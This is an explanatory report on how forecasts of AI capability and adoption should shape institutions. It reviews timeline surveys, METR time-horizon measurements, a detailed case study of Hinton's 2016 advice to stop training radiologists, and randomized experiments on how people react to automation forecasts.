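# How forecasts of AI capabilities and adoption should inform institutional design

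## What it means to design an institution around an AI forecast

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and what effects that use will have. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets and tournaments, and extend measured trends such as the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some people who write laws and approve budgets now take the resulting dates and probabilities into account.

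Institutions here include statutes and the agencies that enforce them, electricity tariffs, training schemes for doctors, and company rules about when staff may use a chatbot. They take time to set up, and they tend to keep running on their original assumptions after those assumptions are no longer true.

A retraining system takes years to legislate and staff, so a government has to decide whether to fund one while mass layoffs from AI are still only a forecast. If it pays for a large system and the layoffs do not come, it has spent the money on the wrong thing. If it waits until the layoffs show up in the statistics, the people who lost their jobs may go through the worst years without help.

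### Capability, deployment and effect

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events that people often confuse when they ask when AI will "arrive". A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast effects. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045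 may therefore both be right.

Two precedents give limited guidance on how long the gaps are. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory, and very capable AI might help with its own deployment in a way that electric motors could not.

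AI models can score well on tests without being able to do a job well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A forecast of scores on that index would therefore not have predicted how well the models did this work.

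### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives a single date or number. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and estimated an even chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date summarizes a wide distribution, but people usually repeat only the date.

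A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a particular event occurs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what would follow if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists expected annual growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050.

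A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future that a plan can be tested against, usually with no probability attached. Karger and colleagues wrote three for their survey. In the "moderate" one, robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can, robots do the dishes as fast as people do, and AI can handle almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. They asked respondents for probabilities, but a transport ministry could use the description without the probabilities by asking whether its licensing rules would still work in that world.

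A trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that puts a rule into effect or starts a review or an action. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone whose plans assume a long timeline should revise that assumption once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own.

Planners can sometimes avoid relying on a forecast by waiting for a trigger before they act. Whether they can depends on how long the response takes to build (*b*) and how much time passes between the trigger and the harm (*w*). If *w* is at least as long as *b*, they can wait. If it is shorter, they have to start work *b − w* before the trigger, with only a forecast to guide them until it occurs. For example, if a retraining system takes five years to build and layoffs follow two years after the trigger, work has to begin three years before the trigger. Planners also have to forecast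 *w* itself.

### Lead time and responsibility

This arithmetic is the main argument for building on forecasts. Well-funded unemployment insurance, portable benefits and a staff able to evaluate AI systems all take years to create, so no legislature can produce them in the month it needs them. On this view, a planner who ignores AI forecasts and copies last year's budget is still forecasting, because they are assuming that little will change, and nobody has had to defend that assumption. Sarma and colleagues add that some early investments, such as those in technical expertise, keep their value even if powerful AI arrives decades late.

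They also raise the objection that, if the possible catastrophe is large enough, the same reasoning justifies almost any amount of precaution. Meanwhile, the harms of acting too early, such as rules that favour large incumbents and research that never happens, are spread out and hard to measure.

The opposing position, which concerns responsibility more than money, holds that when officials or executives present a forecast as fate, they shift responsibility away from the people making the choices, themselves included. Whether AI takes over a kind of work by 2030, for example, depends on purchasing decisions, staffing and tax law. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that existing tax systems let firms deduct the cost of automation equipment while taxing labour, which may push firms to automate more than they otherwise would. A finance minister who treats the resulting job losses as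 a given ignores the part played by the ministry's own policy. Another worry is that the firms that invest most in AI often also publish the shortest timelines, so their spending and their predictions appear to confirm each other, which is one form of what forecasters call reflexivity.

Forecasters do not always treat the future as fixed. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects extremely capable AI very soon. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives a date that assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but it also argues for such a slowdown.

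Both positions can be right about different forecasts, and the distinction between capability and deployment helps to identify which position applies. A tax office has no real influence over when a laboratory builds a model that can audit a company's accounts, so that date is close to an external fact for the office, and the argument from lead time fully applies. But the office decides whether to use the model for audits. A forecast that "tax authorities will have automated auditing by 2032" is therefore partly a prediction of the office's own conduct, and the office would be reasoning in a circle if it used the forecast to justify that conduct. For a national government or an AI laboratory, the capability date is also partly a matter of choice.

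### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November 2026, and all of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

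The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a very different picture. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records on other questions. In April and May, it asked them about an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a middle estimate of 2050 for its arrival. The superforecasters' median estimate for its arrival was 2047.

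Definitions explain some of this gap. The panel's system has to be on sale, has to cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and counts only once more than half the panel agrees that it exists. The AI Futures Project's milestones can be reached inside a laboratory without a public release, and its superhuman researcher need only be good at one kind of work. But its AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything is a harder target in sheer ability than the panel's, and the date for it is still some two decades earlier. Price and availability might explain a delay of a few years, but hardly the rest. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the panel's milestone, if it comes this century, comes by 2039, which is about 20% once the chance that it never comes is included. The AI Futures update therefore gives next year more probability than the typical panellist gives the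 next thirteen years.

Timing accounts for another part, because the panel closed on 11 May, before its members could have seen the evidence that moved Lifland and colleagues most. That evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. They then extend the trend in several ways, most of which put the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The argument is serious, but it relies heavily on one estimate for one company. The group's previous forecasts, less than three months old, also count against it somewhat, because even the most aggressive version of its model had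 given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The group has not settled why the model was wrong.

In other cases the forecast depends almost entirely on the definition. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. Although the two questions mean nearly the same thing, the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who had to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who had to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A planner who uses a date from that survey is therefore also relying on a particular wording of the question.

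### The record on capability

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI, since it has not arrived by any agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of AI timelines, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of predictions that had already failed. They rate the forecasting platform Metaculus as well calibrated on the questions that have resolved. However, good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones.

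One tournament-style question has been settled well before its deadline. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The experts had much the same information, but their answers differed widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter said 81% and another quarter only 30%. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published that month a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On the usual squared-error score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, an answer of 81% scores about 0.04 and an answer of 30% scores 0.49.

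METR's measure of task length allows a finer comparison. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve for each agent, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)), with *a* and *b* estimated from the results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone.

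When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its panel's spring survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute asked what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks, and the public's median was already too low.

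The experts' figure implies a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or one doubling about every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put the more recent doubling time at four months or a little more, which would make the December figure around six hours. The typical panellist seems to have expected a return to the older, slower trend.

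Forecasters with more information made the same kind of error, missing in both directions within a year on the 50% horizon, one of the most closely watched quantities in the field. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model was measured at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, still judged the forecast much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt had erred in the other direction the year before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found it plausible that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, the leading model that month, was measured at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

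The time horizon is itself an imperfect measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would make a rule tied to a fixed horizon take effect about five months early or late.

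It is also unclear what a given horizon would mean outside the test. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, and that horizons differ widely between fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by around 20 months, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that they do not know what horizon, if any, would correspond to fully automated coding.

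Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

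### The record on adoption and economic effects

Forecasts of AI capability can eventually be checked, but those of Karger and colleagues concern 2030 and 2050, so there is little to check them against yet. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. Yet the median forecast in every group was for economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2.0% for the medium run. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon such AI would exist, so even a perfect forecast of capability would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

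Published estimates vary just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite one economist's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. The two use somewhat different measures of productivity, but that does not explain a gap this large.

It is also hard to tell how AI has affected employment so far. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted the technology. In other American data, employment in exposed sectors has lagged, but wages have not fallen. An education ministry could use these findings to justify either cutting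 entry-level training places or keeping them.

Users' reports of AI's usefulness are also weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, but self-reports are probably still unreliable, which matters for adoption forecasts based on what managers say their staff have gained.

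### Which signals hold up

Sarma and colleagues grade the signals that planners commonly cite. The grades measure how consistent and independent each signal is, but they don't directly measure how well it predicts a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Capability needs compute, but compute does not guarantee it |
| Capital investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational, through bubbles or underinvestment |
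| The general shift towards earlier timelines | High | Definitions vary and the pools of forecasters are biased |
| Scaling laws (the regular gain in performance from more compute and data) | Medium | Assumes that present methods and tests continue |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

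Two of the "high" grades, those for investment and shortening timelines, look generous. The two are supposed to be independent signals, but according to the same study, investors' forecasts and spending reinforce each other, and forecasters and laboratories share social networks and so may share mistakes. Compute is the most reliable of the three signals because it consists of physical equipment that somebody has bought, but it is also the least relevant to what a hospital or school would want to know.

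The strong signals in the table concern inputs and a general direction. Decisions about how many people to train, or in which year a rule should take effect, need a date or an estimate of economic effect, and both are among the weaker signals in the bottom rows. Compute and investment may be reason enough to hire people who can test AI systems, whatever the timing, but a ministry cannot use them to decide which training places to cut.

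## The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists. He allowed that it might take ten years, but said there were already plenty of radiologists. He told Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, that the same advice "did not go down too well" when he gave it at a hospital.

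The economist Joshua Gans was at the conference and remembers that nobody on stage objected. He splits the statement into a prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic reading of images, and a prescription, that medicine should stop training people to do it. The prediction fell within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depended on how hospitals work, who pays them and what the law requires, and he had no special knowledge of those subjects.

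The prediction could mean that software will read images more accurately than radiologists do, which is a capability forecast, or that radiologists will no longer read them, which is an adoption forecast. Hinton gave it the second meaning in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). Other people's versions go further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled the prediction in an interview reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026). In his account, Hinton said that AI would replace radiologists completely within five years and that medical schools should stop admitting students at once.

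### How well AI reads images

The capability forecast came true almost immediately on narrow tasks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But CheXNet and most of its successors look for one condition in one kind of image, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* describes a product demonstration in which the software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, because nobody had trained it on that bone. Models can also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a hospital other than the ones that supplied their training data, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), a summary of Mousa's article.

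Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in The Lancet, reports a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI analysed each mammogram first. If it found nothing suspicious, one radiologist signed off the result. Otherwise, two radiologists read the image.

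Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups were about the same size, screening with AI found nearly 30% more cancers. Most of the improvement in the percentage detected therefore came from extra detections, some of which may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

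The trial supports a claim about AI and radiologists working together, because a radiologist remained responsible for every result. Its interim results showed 44% fewer readings. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader and cut human reading by 46%. Both reductions are relative to a system with two readers. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

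Hospital executives and radiologists disagree about how far AI can replace radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, said they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes his remark and disputes it. Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO's recent comments about the specialty* (2026) quotes a Texas radiologist, White, who says that the most technical part of the job "hasn't meaningfully changed". The two may disagree less than their remarks suggest, because Katz's case rested partly on screening mammography, where software is used to answer one question about very similar images, while White was talking about the job as a whole.

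Hinton's five-year prediction had not come true by 2021. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took the ten-year version to mean that, by November 2026, deep learning could completely replace radiologists except where the rules require a physician. That has not happened either. But the capability forecast was partly right, because AI now matches or beats radiologists at interpreting some kinds of image, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* (2026).

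### Training places, staff and pay

The advice to stop training radiologists did much worse. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives figures from Yale researchers who traced the American radiology workforce from 2010. A residency is the hospital training in which a qualified doctor becomes a specialist.

| United States | 2010 | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
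| Radiology residency places | 1,090 | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |
| Radiology residents | 4,584 | 5,630 (2024) | +23% |
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 | 11.5 (2022) | +4% |

Training places rose by 33% but the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12%, partly because the count of radiologists stops in 2022, before a doctor who won a place in 2018 could have finished training. Retirements and other departures account for much of the rest of the gap.

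The number of radiology jobs grew faster than the number of radiologists to fill them. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 open posts in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic, which has adopted AI more eagerly than most hospitals, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder, while its radiology department started using more than 250 AI models.

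### Why faster reading did not mean fewer staff

Hinton now says that he knew too little about what radiologists do. He had based his view on a former student who did not much like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists spend about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and check whether a requested scan is the right one. Gans and his co-authors had looked into radiologists' work for *Prediction Machines*, which listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them.

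Payment rules keep radiologists involved even where the software is good enough to read scans alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let AI issue reports alone would lose those payments.

Liability has a similar effect. Nobody knows who would be liable for a diagnosis that an unsupervised system missed. Insurers are reluctant to cover such systems because one faulty model could harm far more patients than one careless doctor could. Gans points out that this risk is real and would remain even without the regulations.

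Developers also need separate regulatory approval for each condition that a product detects, which takes months and, by Wachter's account, can cost more than $1 million. Hospitals may then pay tens of thousands of dollars a year for each product. Reber (2026), in *A misread MRI led to my spine surgeries*, argues that health care adopts AI mostly to raise revenue and that nobody gets paid for using it to catch misread scans. Reber has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that sells employers tools for steering patients, but Beger and colleagues also conclude that hospitals choose which AI tools to adopt first on financial grounds.

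Doctors also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. Hinton gives this as the first reason his prediction failed. He contrasts radiology with call centres, where he thinks cheaper answers will not lead people to ask many more questions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage also contributed to the increase.

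A rough calculation shows how these things combine. Let *r* be the share of working time that radiologists spend reading, *s* the fraction of reading time that AI saves, and *g* the growth in the number of scans. If all of a radiologist's work grows in line with scans, the staff needed, as a multiple of the original number, is

(1 − *r* × *s*) × (1 + *g*).

If *r* is 36%, *s* is the 44% from the Swedish trial and *g* is 25%, AI saves about 16% of total working time, and the hospital needs 0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05 times as many radiologists, or 5% more. The 44% is generous because it comes from a system with two readers, it counts readings rather than hours, and AI removed the easiest readings. A more typical product may save much less. One company's co-founder told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift.

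The result also depends on how much of the other work grows with scanning. The same hospital would need 11% fewer radiologists if none of it did, and the same number if about two-thirds of it did. Supervising examinations and discussing results probably do grow with scanning, while teaching doesn't have to, so the number of radiologists needed may barely change.

If AI did all the reading and no rule prevented it, the same 25% growth in scans would leave the hospital needing 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80 times as many radiologists, a fifth fewer. Scanning would have to grow by 56% to restore the original number, which would take about 14 years at the recent pace. So Hinton's argument about staffing was not absurd, but it depended on nearly full automation arriving soon.

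Even the time savings are uncertain. Beger and colleagues cite an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some did worse with AI than without it, and neither experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit. Wachter describes a Chinese study of 6,726 radiologists that found burnout was 20% more common among those who used AI. The study was not randomised, so exhausted radiologists may have been more willing to try the software.

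### What medical students said

Several surveys asked whether AI was putting students off radiology. For *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (2020), Brandes, D'Ippolito and colleagues emailed 360 randomly chosen medical students in São Paulo in February 2019, and 101 replied. Of these, 26 had at some point considered radiology. Eleven of the 26 had dropped the idea because of AI and seven for other reasons.

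Eleven out of 26 is a large share of a very small group, and students with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Brandes and colleagues also cite research in which up to 70% of students changed their intended specialty before graduating. The city's training programmes did not obviously suffer either. One leading school had a long list of candidates for its 12 radiology places in 2019, as it had in 2015.

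*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2019 survey of 476 students at three medical schools in Riyadh, about 40% of those approached. Each student ranked radiology twice, once as things stood and once disregarding AI. Radiology was a top-three choice for 125 students in the first ranking and 139 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, which makes a real effect harder to detect. With AI taken into account, radiology dropped out of the top three for 32 students and entered it for 18, so the prospect of working with AI may have attracted some of the 18.

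*Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, collected answers from 1,184 medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in January 2024. According to its summary, AI developments discouraged 396 of them, or 33%, from a career in radiology. But the question was which factors they believed led *medical students* to avoid the field, and they could tick several. The 33% is therefore the share who thought AI deterred their peers. More respondents, 62%, ticked the lack of contact with patients. The survey went out through an open link and reached only 1.7% of the students enrolled at the universities concerned.

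All three surveys recorded opinions and intentions, and none followed students to the specialty they chose. Researchers would have to randomise who hears a forecast to isolate its effect. Still, the surveys make it plausible that talk of automation turned some students away from radiology.

### Whether the forecast caused the shortage

Many people go further and blame Hinton for today's shortage of radiologists. A young doctor writing in The New Republic (2024) calls Hinton's words "consequential" and says they know at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Wachter writes that in 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology residency places because students had decided that the field was too risky. By 2024, the number of American students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

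American interest in radiology fell, but the timing only loosely fits Hinton's remark. Bin Dahmash and colleagues report that interest peaked in 2009, seven years before he spoke, and declined afterwards. Brandes and colleagues mention a 7% fall in demand for American radiology residencies in 2018, but say AI's role was unclear.

A dip in interest reduces the number of radiologists only if residency places go unfilled. Wachter's 41% does not show that they did, because doctors who trained abroad can fill the places that American graduates leave. The Yale figures suggest that recruitment did not collapse. Radiology residency lasts four years, so the 5,630 residents in 2024 average about 1,400 per year of training, close to the 1,449 places offered in 2025. Most of these residents would have won their places between 2020 and 2023, so the count includes the 2020 intake. The totals are too rough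 to rule out a few empty places in the worst years.

The length of training is another reason for doubt. A student who turned away from radiology just after Hinton's remark would otherwise have applied in 2017 at the earliest, finished residency in 2022, and often spent another year or two on a subspecialty. So the forecast had almost no time to affect the 2022 figure of 11.5 radiologists per 100,000 people, which was already barely higher than in 2010.

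The number of training places is a more likely constraint. The Radiological Society of North America's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* says that places have been relatively flat for 30 years because of a lack of federal money. That is hard to reconcile with Yale's 33% rise since 2010. Perhaps federal funding stayed flat while hospitals paid for extra places themselves. Either way, there are more applicants than the programmes can take. At one New York hospital, applications doubled from 600 to 1,200 in seven years.

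The forecast probably changed who became a radiologist more than how many did. It might also have made hospitals or governments slower to fund new training places, which would have reduced the number of trainees without leaving any place empty. The number of places still rose, but nobody can tell from that how much it would have risen without the forecast.

### What a planner could have done

Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes ten or eleven years of training after college: four at medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology and usually one or two in a subspecialty. If a planner had taken Hinton's advice in 2017 and closed every residency place, the supply of new radiologists would not have fallen until 2022. By the end of 2026, the country would have lost five years' worth of new radiologists. Even at the 2010 intake, that is about 5,450 people, or one in seven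 of the 2022 workforce. If the planner had waited for the ten-year deadline to pass before reopening the places in 2027, the first new radiologists would have finished in 2032, and the total loss would have been nearly 11,000. Most of the harm would have fallen on patients, who would have waited longer for scan results, and on the remaining radiologists, who would have had more work.

Training too many radiologists is also hard to undo. Roughly 1,100 radiologists a year qualified between 2010 and 2022, and the workforce grew by about 330 a year, so some 800 a year, or 2% of the workforce, must have left. If AI made a fifth of radiologists unnecessary, as in the full-automation case above, the surplus would take nearly ten years to disappear even with no new trainees. This is a fair argument for adding training places more slowly when automation looks close, but it does not justify ending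 intake because of Hinton's forecast of five years or perhaps ten.

A planner did not have to commit ten years ahead, though. Medical school prepares doctors for every specialty, and they choose radiology only near the end. A health ministry can therefore keep medical school places steady and adjust radiology places each year, about five years before the new specialists are needed. Changes in the conditions that held Hinton's prediction back would be good triggers for cutting places. If Medicare began to pay for reports without a physician's final reading, or insurers began to cover them, a planner would have much better grounds for cuts than a date predicted by any expert. Vacancies and the time radiologists spend on each scan would also help a planner decide.

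Beger and colleagues recommend planning for a range of futures. Each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. In Korchi's, the profession grows with demand for imaging. In Beger's, fewer radiologists do a harder and better job. In Agten's, the profession splits into a small elite, a group who perform procedures by hand, and a large remote workforce that checks AI reports for modest pay. Subspecialty knowledge and skill in practical procedures protect a radiologist's career in all three, so a training programme can teach more of both without deciding which future to expect.

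Forecasts matter much less when training is short. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, than a labour market of its size would normally have. Jones's employer, the University of California, San Francisco, is starting an 18-month course for them at $15,000 per trainee. The university can set the size of each class by current vacancies, which nobody can do for specialists who take a decade to train.

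### Early or wrong

Hinton has revised his position several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said AI would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about timing but not direction. In June 2026 he called himself "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

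The New Republic article objects that a prediction of this kind can always be updated, no matter how often it fails. But the advice to "stop training radiologists now" was wrong even if the prediction eventually comes true, because it made sense only if the change was due before new trainees could have much of a career. A doctor who started residency in 2017 has already been qualified for some years, during a shortage.

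AI has not yet taken over most of the reading, so radiology shows only what happens when software does part of a job under rules that require a doctor. It is therefore too early to conclude, as Gans does, that other workers should worry less about AI. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and argues that the canary is still alive. Wachter expects any job losses to take several decades, but he suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number to interpret far more images.

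A student who finishes college in 2026 and goes into radiology will complete training in 2036 or 2037, within the 2033 to 2038 range of Hinton's revised forecast. That student has more reason to take the forecast seriously than students did in 2016. The student will also have more evidence, because payment rules, insurers' terms and the number of scans will give some warning before it is time to choose a specialty.

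## Experiments that told people when AI might automate jobs

The surveys of medical students could not isolate the effect of Hinton's forecast, because nobody had chosen at random who would hear it. Economists and political scientists have since run randomized experiments with forecasts and estimates about automation. They show the information to one randomly chosen group, show nothing to another, and ask both the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference.

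### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, American political scientists, tested forecasts with different arrival dates for AI in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" that could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers, nurses and many others. The arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said which policies they supported.

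The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or public money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast expected automation slightly sooner than the control group and were more worried about technological unemployment, but their policy views were no different.

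Of the three forecast groups, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the question was about job loss within the next decade, which makes the result odd, because a 2060 date suggests the next decade is fairly safe. Menon and Zhang think 2060 may have sounded more believable than 2026, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Another possible explanation is that all three forecasts raised worry slightly and, by chance, only the 2060 group's increase was statistically significant. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison of two groups that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

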